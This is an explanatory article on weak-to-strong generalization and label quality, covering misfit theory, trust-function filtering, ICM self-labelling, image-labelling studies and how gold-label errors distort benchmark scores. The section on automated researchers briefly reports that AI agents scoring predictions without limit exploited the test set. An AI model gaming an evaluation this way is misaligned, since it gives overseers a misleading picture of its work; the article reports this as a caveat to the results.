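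Human labels probably fall between these two conditions. The prompt doesn't contain the annotator's answer, but common misconceptions appear often in training text, so a language model is likely to be better at reproducing them than GPT-4 was at reproducing GPT-2's mistakes.

The other difference is pretraining leakage. Pretraining text includes people's answers to many similar questions, so the student has already seen better supervision than the weak labels. Knowledge that no human has written down may be harder to draw out. The image experiment is some evidence that leakage is not the whole explanation, because DINO saw no labels in pretraining and the student still recovered 41.5 percent of the gap.

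In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained students from 154 saved stages of the pretraining of one model with about 7 billion parameters and 317 from another, using preference labels from a model with about 1 billion parameters. Students from the earliest stages did not beat the supervisor. Later ones beat it by growing amounts until the improvement levelled off, and Yao and colleagues attribute this levelling off to errors in the supervisor's labels. Students did best when a simple linear classifier could already detect the relevant concept, such as harmlessness, in the pretrained model's internal activations.

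So the student's extra accuracy comes largely from what it learned before it saw the labels. When the labels come from human annotators, this earlier learning can help or hurt, because the pretraining text contains both knowledge that could correct a careless annotator and misconceptions that most annotators share.

### How much of the supervisor's error survives

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derive a formula for the student's improvement when labels are numbers and error is squared distance. It depends on the misfit, which is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the supervisor's labels after training. They assume the following:

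- Training finds the closest fit to the supervisor's labels among all the functions the student can represent.
- This set of functions is convex, meaning that a weighted average of any two of them is also in the set. This holds, for example, when training adjusts only the model's final linear layer.
- The set contains the target.

Call the target f, the supervisor's label w and the student's answer s. Writing w − f as (w − s) + (s − f) and squaring gives:

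average (w − f)² = average (w − s)² + average (s − f)² + 2 × average (w − s)(s − f)

The left side is the supervisor's error. The first two terms on the right are the misfit and the student's error. To show that the last term cannot be negative, suppose the student's answer moves a small fraction t of the way from s towards f. Convexity guarantees that the student can represent this new answer. Its squared distance from the supervisor's labels is:

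average (w − s)² + 2t × average (w − s)(s − f) + t² × average (s − f)²

If the average in the middle term were negative, a small enough t would bring the student closer to the labels than s is. But s is already the closest fit, so that is impossible. Leaving out the last term of the first equation therefore gives:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The student improves on its supervisor by at least the misfit. When the functions the student can represent are all the linear combinations of some features, the gain equals the misfit, as in Pythagoras's theorem. The student then keeps only the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent.

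Li and Cai (2026) say in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that supervisor error the student can represent is "inherited in full". Suppose the supervisor's average squared error is 5, and the student can represent 3 of that but not the other 2. After training, the student's error is 3. If the student could represent all 5, its error would also be 5.

This applies to any systematic human bias that the student can represent. In the earlier complaints example, the student would keep the annotators' 10-point leniency, since a constant offset is among the easiest patterns to learn. It would lose only the noise, which no model can predict from the complaint's text. The student would also learn a subtler bias, such as underrating politely written complaints, since language models can easily detect politeness.

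Charikar and colleagues found that the gain closely matched the misfit in experiments with artificial and real data. Later work loosens the assumptions. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to the loss function normally used for classification. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) obtains a related result without requiring convexity.

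The theorem assumes that training finds the best possible fit, whereas real students train briefly on limited data. The formula can therefore be consistent with the finding that larger students copy fewer mistakes, even though a larger model can represent more functions. Charikar and colleagues also attribute the student's strength to its internal representation, which may make the target simple to express and the supervisor's errors complicated. This would not stop the student from copying human biases that are simple to express in that representation.

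The assumption that the student can represent the target matters just as much. Li and Cai show that without this assumption, a linear student's error is exactly the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent plus the part of the target that it cannot represent.

| Supervisor's error the student can represent | Supervisor's error it cannot represent | Part of the target it cannot represent | Student's error | Gain |
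|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 7 | −2 |

In the last row, the student disagrees with its supervisor partly because it has missed something the supervisor got right. Goldberg's linear formulas also lost the psychologists' valid insights about combinations of scores. A researcher can measure misfit without true answers, but a large misfit is evidence of improvement only if the student can represent the target. Li and Cai prove that even unlimited unlabelled data may not reveal whether the student has improved.

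Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied supervisors with a known systematic bias. One of their datasets shows land birds and water birds, usually against a matching background, so a model can learn to judge the bird by its background. Only 5 percent of the original training images have a mismatch. When the supervisor and student both trained on images with this imbalance, the student outperformed its supervisor. Surprisingly, the gain shrank as the student's images became more balanced. A likely reason is that a balanced set contains more of the images that the supervisor labels badly.

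To remedy this, Liu and colleagues added a filter after the first round of training. They retrained the student on only the images about which it was most confident, using a loss function that tolerates wrong labels better. This raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. When the supervisor was biased and the student's images were balanced, the filter removed a disproportionate share of the mismatched images. Accuracy still improved on average for the group of images that the student classified least accurately, but they could check this only because they had the true labels and knew which group each image belonged to.

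### Automated researchers and a PGR of 0.97

By 2026 AI agents could search for better training methods themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 look for better ways to train a student with 4 billion parameters from a supervisor with 0.5 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies was better. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

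The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which let them exploit the test set, so results on other tasks are better evidence for their methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method reached 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging computer code, still about twice the human baseline. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on code. It relied heavily on the student's predictions from before training, which were much less accurate for code.

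Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a percentage point, which was within the noise. They tested a method that had scored 0.78 in the original experiment, so the result doesn't show whether the method that scored 0.97 would have done better.

The method they transferred descends from Dawid and Skene's procedure. It estimates how likely the supervisor is to be wrong on each example, using features such as the supervisor's confidence and whether the student's prediction matches the supervisor's label. It then combines that label with the student's prediction, trains the student on the result, and repeats the process with the improved student. Where the supervisor seems unreliable, the new label mostly reflects the student's earlier prediction. Wen and colleagues think the method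 failed at production scale because the untrained model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels.

Another of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.75, filtered out half of the training set. It favoured examples whose labels fitted the student's internal representation of the data, for instance because similar examples had the same label. Both methods use the student to correct the supervisor. They remove error if the student's prior predictions are closer to the intended target than the labels are, and cause drift if they are further away. The agents could tell which was happening only from the score against known answers.

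### Why PGR needs known answers

PGR measures how much of the benefit of ground-truth training a student gets from weaker labels. Calculating it requires true answers twice, to train the ceiling model and to score all three models. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that researchers will have no such answers for tasks that people cannot evaluate. They develop methods on tasks with known answers and hope that the methods carry over. They checked their students against the true answers many times during development, though they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks for later tests.

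The same difficulty arises wherever human judgement is the only source of answers. If a company wants to know whether its model labels hateful comments better than its annotators do, it can collect more careful human labels and treat them as ground truth. The resulting PGR would measure how closely the model approaches one trained on the careful labels, including any errors those labels share. EleutherAI concludes that checking whether a student has generalised as intended requires a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

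Without such a signal, the company can measure only how often its model disagrees with the annotators. Suppose they disagree on 150 of 1,000 comments, and each comment is either hateful or not. The model is 5 percentage points more accurate than the annotators if it is right about 100 of the 150, and 5 points less accurate if it is right about 50. The disagreement rate is 15 percent in both cases.

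## Experiments in which selected or model-made labels beat human or ground-truth labels

When a model and its labellers disagree, researchers can train another model to predict which is right. Uzunoğlu and colleagues call this second model a trust function, and they trained a better chess player on filtered labels than on the official answers. Other researchers have a language model search for a set of labels that are consistent with each other, without using any right answers. Both approaches have beaten human or ground-truth labels on some tests, and control experiments help show how much of the gain came from better labels.

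### How a trust function chooses labels

A trust function is a small network that predicts from the labelling model's internal state whether a label is right. The procedure has four steps:

1. A weak supervisor answers questions from a source dataset with known answers, and the researchers mark each of its answers right or wrong.
2. They save the supervisor's internal state at the end of each answer. For the smallest supervisor, this is a list of about a thousand numbers from its last layer.
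3. They train the small network to predict from these numbers whether the answer is right. Its output, between 0 and 1, is the trust score.
4. The supervisor labels a new set of questions. The researchers keep the labels with the highest trust scores and train the student on them.

A common measure of such a network is its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. In one chess test, the AUC was 0.96 when the network was given the internal state from the end of the supervisor's answer, and 0.74 when it was given the state from the end of the question.

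The method requires correct answers, but not to the questions the student trains on. Uzunoğlu and colleagues took them from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, for general knowledge and from a set of competition problems for mathematics. They used other puzzles from the same collection, published by the chess site Lichess, for chess. They also trained the chess supervisor on 10,000 official answers so that it would write its moves in a usable form. The chess experiment therefore compares training the student directly on official answers with using official answers to build the supervisor and the filter.

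A trust function learns to treat the answers in its source dataset as correct, so if those answers share an error, it will learn to trust labels that repeat the error. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also warn that filtering could amplify biases in the supervisor's internal representations.

The network's skill depends on the form of the task. A network trained on chess had an AUC of 0.56 on general-knowledge questions, barely better than guessing. One trained on MMLU averaged 0.92 on five other multiple-choice tests. Its AUC was at least 0.997 on three sets of science questions, 0.85 on a fourth, and 0.76 on SocialIQA, a test about social situations that depends most on human judgement. The near-perfect scores could mean that the network's training data included some of the same questions.

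### Where ground truth still wins

Uzunoğlu and colleagues compared filtered labels with the same number of ground-truth labels in 21 settings, each with a different combination of task, supervisor and student. Most of the models came from two open families, Qwen3 and OLMo 2. The table counts only statistically significant differences.

| Task | Filtered labels better | No clear difference | Ground truth better |
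|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Mathematics | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Chess, Qwen3 models | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Chess, OLMo 2 models | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| All | 5 | 9 | 7 |

To get these counts, the researchers looked at which student scored higher in each setting and then tested for a difference in that direction only, which doubles the chance of a false positive. A two-sided test at the same 5 percent level leaves three wins for filtered labels, all by Qwen3 students learning chess, and four for ground truth.

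On general knowledge, students trained on filtered labels and students trained on ground truth never differed by more than a point. In mathematics, ground truth was ahead in all five settings, by 0.6 to 1 point. With the Qwen3 supervisors, the students came this close even though roughly three in ten of the kept labels were wrong, but this test was not very sensitive to label quality. One student with 4 billion parameters solved 10.9 percent of the test problems before training, 19.6 percent after training on unfiltered labels, 22.0 percent with filtered labels and 22.9 percent with ground truth.

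The biggest losses for filtered labels were in chess. An OLMo 2 student with 13 billion parameters solved 41.5 percent of the puzzles after training on filtered labels and 54.5 percent after training on official answers. Of the labels the filter kept, 93 percent matched the official answers, close to the 95 percent for Qwen3, so accurate labels don't guarantee good training data. The filter mostly keeps puzzles that the supervisor can already solve, and the larger OLMo students may have needed harder ones.

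The best result for filtered labels came from the Qwen3 student with 14 billion parameters, but it was measured against a low score. That student reached only 39.9 percent when trained on official answers, whereas an OLMo 2 student of similar size learned far more from the same number of official answers.

### Separating the labels from the choice of puzzles

A filter changes both which puzzles the student trains on and which answers it learns. To separate these effects, Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the selected puzzles but restored the official answers. The gain from selection is the difference between training on this set and training on random puzzles with official answers. The gain from the labels is the further difference when the supervisor's labels replace the official answers on the selected puzzles.

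| Student's parameters | Random puzzles, official answers | Selected puzzles, official answers | Selected puzzles, supervisor's labels | Gain from selection | Gain from labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 23.0% | 24.8% | 25.4% | +1.8 | +0.6 |
| 4 billion | 36.3% | 35.3% | 35.4% | −1.0 | +0.1 |
| 8 billion | 37.0% | 36.2% | 38.0% | −0.8 | +1.8 |
| 14 billion | 39.9% | 43.6% | 44.1% | +3.7 | +0.5 |

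Uzunoğlu and colleagues conclude that the main gains come from selection. That is true of the largest student, where selection accounts for almost nine tenths of the gain, and of the smallest. But for the student with 8 billion parameters, the selected puzzles were slightly worse training data than random ones, and the labels account for the whole gain. Filtering lowered the score overall for the student with 4 billion parameters.

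Some of these differences may come from chance variation between training runs, because the significance tests account only for chance differences between test puzzles. When the researchers doubled the number of official answers from 25,000 to 50,000, the 4-billion-parameter student's score fell from 38.7 to 36.3 percent, a larger change than all but one of the gains and losses in the last two columns.

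The selected puzzles were also easier than average, according to Lichess's difficulty ratings. To find out how much this mattered, the researchers drew random puzzles with the same spread of difficulty and trained students on the supervisor's labels for them. The smallest student improved from 22.1 to 24.8 percent, most of the way to the 25.4 percent it reached with the filter. The 4-billion-parameter student improved from 27.0 to 29.7 percent, still far below its 35.4 percent with the filter. The two largest students got slightly worse. Easier puzzles therefore explain little of the filter's advantage over unfiltered labels for large students. This control used only the supervisor's labels, so it doesn't show how well the largest student would have done with official answers to equally easy puzzles.

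Another possible explanation is that the selected puzzles have more in common. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that the student's corrections from selected puzzles point in more similar directions than those from random puzzles, which could make training more efficient.

The gain from labels is small but harder to explain away. Restoring the official answers changed only 4.73 percent of the labels, about 2,400 out of 50,000. Every student trained on the restored labels did slightly worse, even though the test counted only the official answer as right. If the supervisor's moves in those puzzles had been plain mistakes, correcting them should have helped.

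The researchers checked the disputed moves by using Stockfish, a leading chess engine, to evaluate the position after the supervisor's move and after the official one. The supervisor's move was often stronger, and about two thirds of the moves they examined led to a forced checkmate. A position can have more than one winning move, but the answer key lists only one, so at least some of the labels that beat ground truth did so because the ground truth was incomplete. The check is convincing because Stockfish's evaluation doesn't depend on the answer key or the language models. The researchers could also have used Stockfish to score the students' test moves, which would show whether the official answers understate what the students learned.

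Repeating the process increased the advantage. In a chain of Qwen3 models, each trained student became the supervisor of the next larger one, and the final 14-billion-parameter student solved 48.2 percent of the puzzles. A student of the same size trained by an 8-billion-parameter supervisor without the chain solved 46.1 percent. The chain still relied on official answers, which the researchers used to train its trust functions.

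### Labels that a model makes for itself

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to do without known answers altogether. In their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a pretrained language model labels a set of examples, and the researchers then train the same model on those labels. ICM searches for labels with a high score on this formula:

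score = α × Σ log P(label | its example, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

The sum, called mutual predictability, measures how well the model can guess each label from the others. For each label, the researchers put the other labelled examples in the prompt and record the probability the model gives that label. If four labels each get a probability of 0.9, the logarithms add up to −0.42. If one label doesn't fit, so that its probability is 0.1 and the others fall to 0.8, the sum is −2.97. The constant α, usually 50, sets how much mutual predictability counts compared with contradictions.

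Predictability alone would favour giving every example the same label, since that is the easiest pattern to guess. Rules against contradictions prevent this, such as that two different answers to a mathematics problem cannot both be right, or that two replies cannot each be better than the other.

Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight, and remove any contradictions.
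2. Pick another example, which may already have a label. Examples that could contradict existing labels get priority.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the others.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent ways of labelling the two examples and keep the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the new set if its score is higher. If the score has changed by a negative amount Δ, keep the new set with probability exp(Δ/T), and otherwise go back to the old one.
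6. Repeat from step 2.

T starts at 10 and falls during the search. At first, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61 percent chance of being accepted. By the time T reaches 1, the chance is below 1 percent. Accepting some bad changes early on helps the search recover from a poor start. In one test, all the initial labels were wrong, and the final accuracy fell only moderately.

People influence the result only through the task wording, such as "more helpful and harmless", and the rules about contradictions, which are all that connect the labels to the intended target.

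The table compares Llama 3 models trained on different labels. The GSM8K task here is to judge whether solutions to school mathematics problems are correct. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and the Alpaca task is to choose the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot replies. The last task is to identify which of two blog posts a man wrote.

| Task | Gold or human labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM labels |
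|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% (gold) | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% (gold) | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% (one annotator per pair) | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Author's gender | 80.5% (gold) | 77.0% | 79.7% |

Models trained on ICM's labels scored within about a point of models trained on gold labels on three tasks, but did not surpass them. The gold labels for GSM8K are themselves partly model-made, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked the intermediate steps of each solution.

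### What the Alpaca comparison measures

Of the four tasks, ICM beat human labels only on Alpaca, which is also the only one whose right answers are human opinions. One annotator labeled each of the 2,048 training pairs. For the 933 test pairs, Wen and colleagues used the majority vote of four annotators.

A model trained on the human labels therefore learned from one person's noisy choices, and the test measured how well it predicted a less noisy version of the same judgement. No annotator wrote ICM's labels, so they contain no annotator noise, and removing that noise could produce a gain of 2.5 points. The gain shows that ICM was better at predicting what a small group of people would choose. The test can't show that ICM judges helpfulness better than the group does, because it counts every departure from the majority as an error. Training another model on majority votes would show whether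 ICM has any advantage once most of the noise is gone.

The gain is also small, at about 23 of the 933 pairs. The reported margins of error, 0.6 and 0.7 points, reflect only variation across three training runs. They leave out the uncertainty from sampling the test pairs, which gives each score a standard error of about 1.5 points.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether pretrained models tolerate wrong labels so well that any labels of similar accuracy would have worked. They reversed randomly chosen gold labels until the accuracy matched that of ICM's labels. When they used the two sets as examples in prompts, the models always did substantially better with ICM's labels. As in the experiments by Burns and colleagues, performance depended on which examples were mislabeled as well as how many.

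Wen and colleagues suggest that ICM's labels fit better with what the model already treats as correct. That would help a model whose existing idea of the task is right. But mistakes that consistently follow a wrong rule are also coherent. This control therefore shows that coherent labels are easier to learn from, but it can't show that they are closer to the intended target.

### A factual task and a planted preference

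The blog task is better evidence that model-made labels can be more accurate than human ones, because the bloggers reported their own gender, so the right answers don't depend on anyone's judgement of the text. Wen and colleagues hired five native speakers with extensive reading and writing experience, who were right on 60 percent of 100 test pairs and 53.8 percent of 48 training pairs. Guessing would give 50 percent. The model trained on ICM labels was right about 80 percent of the time, as was one trained on the true answers.

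Here ICM was much more accurate than people, and shared human error in the scoring can't explain the gap. But the annotators were barely better than chance, so their labels contained little information. The result applies to tasks that a model can already do better than the people labelling them.

Wen and colleagues designed a case where ICM should fail by inventing a person who likes poems about the sun. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun", and they always labeled that poem as better. The model judging the pairs was told only to decide which poem was better. ICM did no better than random guessing.

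This failure was inevitable because neither the prompt nor the poems contained any sign of the preference. It is still informative because labels based on some other idea of a good poem can be perfectly coherent, and the score ICM maximises would not show that they had nothing to do with the intended target.

An organisation's intended target probably matches the model's own concept on most items and differs on some. Suppose a company's rules for judging replies match the model's idea of helpfulness on 90 percent of pairs and contradict it on the other 10 percent. Annotators who know the rules make random mistakes on 20 percent of all pairs, while ICM's labels follow the model's idea exactly. ICM's labels are then 90 percent accurate and the annotators' are 80 percent accurate. But on the pairs where the rules contradict the model's idea, the annotators are still right 80 percent of the time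 and ICM is always wrong. ICM has removed the random mistakes but also drifted from the company's rules, and the overall score shows only that the gain is greater than the loss.

ICM also did less well against better human labels. Wen and colleagues trained reward models on ICM labels and on the production-quality human labels used at Anthropic, then tested them on RewardBench, a public test for reward models. With 5,000 pairs, ICM was slightly ahead when the underlying model was Claude 3.5 Haiku, but behind with the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. On two difficult parts of the test, most of the reward models did little better than guessing, while the Sonnet model trained on human labels reached 66 percent. Human labels were scarcer in another comparison, and there ICM won: 5,000 pairs labelled by ICM beat 512 labelled by people, by 6 points with Sonnet and 15 with Haiku. (A chat assistant trained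 with ICM labels also matched one trained with human labels on average, but the judge was another reward model.)

### Simpler methods that do nearly as well

In January 2026 Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested which parts of ICM produced its results. They measured how much each simpler method closed the gap between a model with no labelled examples in its prompt and one with many gold-labelled examples.

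Putting a few examples with random labels in the prompt closed 53 to 93 percent of this gap, depending on the dataset. These examples show the model the form of the task, though their labels carry no information about the right answers. On Alpaca, using one example with a random label gave results within a percentage point of those with gold labels.

A method called consistent bootstrapping closed 83 to 100 percent of the gap. The model first answers without examples, and the researchers correct any contradictions in its answers. Some of these answers become the examples in the next prompt, and the process repeats. The method doesn't calculate mutual predictability, but it may increase it indirectly because each label is chosen in view of the others.

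These results weaken any conclusion about human labels from Alpaca. If random labels in a prompt work almost as well as gold ones, a 2.5-point difference between two sets of training labels is poor evidence about which set is more accurate. A small amount of training on this task seems to bring out a judgement the model already has.

Shrivastava and colleagues found problems with the other benchmarks too. On TruthfulQA, information from the gold labels leaked into a method that was supposed to work without them, because the rules about contradictions said that answers to the same question had to get the same label if their gold labels matched. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers. The rule forces all four to have the same label, so a model that correctly labels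 one of them as wrong gets the other three right as well.

On the blog task, the untrained model was already right about 75 percent of the time, compared with about 65 percent in the original study. The original study's lower figure may be due to a stray space at the end of its prompts, which made Llama models predict a number instead of a word. By these figures, the model had most of its advantage over the annotators before ICM or any other method supplied labels.

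When the published ICM code was rerun on Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75 percent, then fell to about 46 percent before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On the blog task, accuracy peaked at about 65 percent and then fell to about 60. The original researchers confirmed that the settings were the same, and other teams reported similar problems. Finding the best point to stop requires known answers, as it did with the student models that Burns and colleagues trained.

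The amount of training data also mattered. Wen and colleagues had used about 2,000 examples per task. With about 30,000, training on gold labels improved accuracy by around 10 points, while the simple methods mostly either didn't improve or fell almost to chance. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test ICM itself at this size. They suggest that larger training runs teach the model something new, which a model's own labels cannot do. Comparisons with small training sets therefore favour model-made labels by leaving out most of what people's labels could add.

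They also note that all these datasets suit the method, since each has a clear right answer and no competing idea that is more prominent in the model. They think the method may fail where many people share a belief that is consistent but wrong.

### Image studies in which human labels won

Two studies from late 2026 compared human and model-made labels as training data for image models, and human labels won clearly in both.

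For *E-Waste-Bench*, Lobandi, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) collected 328,000 photographs of new and used data-centre hardware, such as hard drives, memory modules and power supplies. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, sorted the training images into 24 classes of part. Eight graduate students in electrical and computer engineering labelled the test images and could choose "none" for anything outside those classes.

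The two kinds of label were compared using a classifier that had already learned from the model-made labels and was right on 64.1 percent of the 9,761 test images. These images were divided into five parts, and the classifier was trained further on four parts and tested on the fifth, until each part had served as the test. This was done once with the human labels and once with the model-made labels for the same images.

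| Further training | All images | Images people placed in a class | Images people marked "none" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 72.1% | 34.1% |
| Model-made labels | 62.6% | 73.8% | 21.0% |
| Human labels | 68.9% | 75.3% | 44.8% |

The gap of 6.2 points (95 percent confidence interval 5.4 to 7.0) must come from the labels, because the images were the same. About four fifths of it comes from the images that people marked "none", which make up only 21 percent of the test. The labelling model assigned a class to 78 percent of those images. On images that people placed in one of the 24 classes, human labels were only 1.5 points ahead.

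So most of the shortfall came from the labelling model systematically drawing the boundary around the 24 classes too widely. Adding more labels of the same kind wouldn't fix this. Lobandi and colleagues found that the classifier's accuracy against human labels levelled off after about a quarter of the original training data, while its accuracy against model-made labels kept rising, so the extra data only taught it to imitate the labelling model more closely.

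The human labels had an advantage in this comparison because the same eight people labelled both the training and the test images, so a classifier could gain by learning their habits. Two annotators chose the same class only 74 percent of the time, and more than half of their disagreements were about "none", so the human boundary between "none" and the other classes was uncertain too. The annotators also saw three suggested classes for each image, and 62 percent of their first answers matched the top suggestion. If the suggestions influenced them, the human labels were closer to the model-made ones than they would otherwise have been, which favoured the model-made labels.

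In one of the study's other experiments, filtering the labels made a detector less accurate. Two models had drawn boxes around the parts in the training images and named them. A detector trained on all the boxes correctly named 59.8 percent of the main objects in the test, but one trained only on boxes that both models agreed on correctly named 30.6 percent. This may be because the models agreed most often on a narrow range of easy parts, which left the detector with few examples of the rest.

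In *Taurus*, Hu and Sharma (2026) used an automated program to outline the aorta, the body's largest artery, in medical scans. A Claude model then reviewed and corrected the outlines. They compared image models trained on labels from the first version of this system with image models trained on human labels. They scored the models by overlap with human outlines, where 1 is a perfect match.

| What the model had to outline | Trained on system's labels | Trained on human labels |
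|---|---|---|
| Whole aneurysm, a bulge in the artery | 0.699 | 0.975 |
| Blood channel and calcium deposits | 0.522 | 0.804 |

Many of the system's errors were large and systematic. In 17 of the 98 scans in the second dataset, the file gave the wrong orientation and the program placed the aorta on the spine. The reviewing model flagged all 17 for human review. But on four of the six datasets, its flags were little better than chance at identifying bad labels, with an AUC between 0.50 and 0.63. A filter based on its verdicts would catch scans like the 17 but miss most of the subtler errors.

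Hu and Sharma later improved the system, raising the median overlap for whole aneurysms from 0.50 to 0.90 on a small set of scans, most of them chosen because the first version had done badly on them. They haven't yet tested the new labels as training data, so the large gap in the table applies only to the first version. They also found probable errors in the human outlines of two other datasets, but no expert has decided which outlines are right.

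## How gold labels are made and what their errors do to a comparison

The probable mistakes that Hu and Sharma found in human outlines of the aorta affect scoring as well as training. How much such mistakes distort a comparison depends on how people made the gold labels and whether the model makes the same mistakes.

### Where gold labels come from

| Method | What it takes as the truth | Typical error |
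|---|---|---|
| One annotator | That person's answer | Slips and personal habits |
| Majority vote | The most common answer | Misconceptions that most annotators share |
| Expert panel | The answer the experts settle on | Misconceptions common in the profession |
| Later outcome | What happened, or what a more decisive test found | Missing outcomes for some cases |
| Program or proof check | Whatever passes the check | A check that is stricter or looser than the task |
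| Model-assisted check | A label that survives comparison with models' answers | Mistakes that the label and the models share |

Hard tests often rely on one person per question, because few people could answer it. For *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), contributors wrote both the questions and the answers. They sometimes discovered that their answer was wrong when they wrote out a full solution, and some changed their answers after reading models' replies.

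Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, compared a majority vote of crowdworkers with an expert panel on photographs from ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, whose labels a program had flagged as suspicious. Crowdworkers spent about 5 seconds on each photograph and experts 67 seconds. The crowdworkers found a problem with 42 percent of the labels and the experts with 41 percent. But the crowdworkers accepted the program's suggested replacement for 25 percent of the photographs and the experts for 18 percent, partly because the experts more often decided that neither label fitted. If the experts were right, the vote was good at finding bad labels but sometimes replaced them with other bad ones.

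Later outcomes avoid the annotators' misconceptions, but researchers rarely have them for every case. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviews 209 articles on how to evaluate medical tests without a perfect reference. Doctors may give the decisive test to only some patients because it is expensive or invasive, and judging a new test by those patients alone biases the result.

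A computer can check a mathematical proof with near certainty, though a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Models can help find mistakes in human answer keys. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, flagged every multiple-choice question on which at most one model's answer matched the key. A manual check then confirmed that the key to one high-school exam was wrong on two of the 25 multiple-choice questions.

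### When the gold labels have random errors

Suppose a model answers yes/no questions with true accuracy a, and the gold labels are wrong on a random fraction e of the questions. The model's answer matches the gold label if both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance of a match is:

observed agreement = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a

When the gold labels' error rate e is 10 percent, a model that is right 90 percent of the time scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent. A model that is right 95 percent of the time scores 86 percent. The label errors multiply the gap by 1 − 2e, shrinking it from 5 points to 4. If both models answer the same questions, a researcher needs about 1.6 times as many questions to detect the smaller gap with the same confidence.

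The better model still scores higher, and a researcher who knows e can recover its true accuracy by subtracting e from the score and dividing by 1 − 2e. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues list seven methods of this kind in medicine. These use separate error rates for the reference test in sick and healthy people, because the two rates usually differ.

When questions have many possible answers, a model's wrong answer rarely matches a wrong gold label, so agreement is close to a(1 − e). The two models would then score about 81 and 85.5 percent.

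### When the model shares those errors

Without independence, the score also depends on q, the share of questions that the model and the gold labels both get wrong. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so for yes/no questions:

observed agreement = 1 − (1 − a − q) − (e − q) = a − e + 2q

When a model and the gold label make the same mistake on a question, the model's score is therefore two questions higher than if they had made those mistakes on separate questions. The table shows four models tested against gold labels that are wrong 10 percent of the time.

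| Model | True accuracy | Both wrong (q) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 90% | 1% | 82% |
| Exactly the gold labels' errors | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Independent errors | 95% | 0.5% | 86% |
| No errors | 100% | 0% | 90% |

Gold-label errors that are independent of the models' errors narrow the gaps between scores, but errors that a model shares with the gold labels can reverse the ranking. A model with 90 percent accuracy makes 10 mistakes in 100 questions. If more than three of those mistakes match mistakes in the gold labels, it outscores the 95 percent model. If more than five match, it outscores a model that is always right. Models trained on filtered labels are particularly prone to this because the same annotators, guidelines or labelling model are often used to produce both the training labels and the gold labels.

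Knowing e is no longer enough to correct the score. If gold labels are wrong on 10 percent of yes/no questions, a model that scores 82 percent could have a true accuracy anywhere from 72 to 92 percent. Statistical models can estimate shared errors from several imperfect tests, but Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report that such models can fit the same data well and still give different accuracy estimates when they make different assumptions about those errors.

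### Errors in older test sets

Northcutt and colleagues looked for wrong labels in ten widely used collections of images, text and sound. They used confident learning to flag suspicious labels, then showed each flagged example to five crowdworkers. For the two largest collections, they showed the crowdworkers only a random sample of the flagged examples. They estimated that at least 3.3 percent of the labels were wrong on average, ranging from 0.15 percent for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10 percent for QuickDraw, a set of sketches.

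For ImageNet, the measured label error rate was 6 percent, or 2,916 of 50,000 photographs. This is probably far too low, because experts who reviewed a sample of unflagged photographs found problems with 16 percent of them. Northcutt and colleagues therefore put the true rate closer to 20 percent.

Correcting the labels left the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models largely unchanged, despite the paper's title. The ranking changed dramatically only on the 1,428 photographs for which the crowdworkers agreed on a different label. On these, correcting the labels moved the large model NASNet from first to 29th and the much smaller ResNet-18 from last to first. Some reversal was inevitable, since a model's answer cannot match both the original label and the corrected one. ResNet-50, a model related to ResNet-18, had also suggested the replacement labels, which may have helped ResNet-18.

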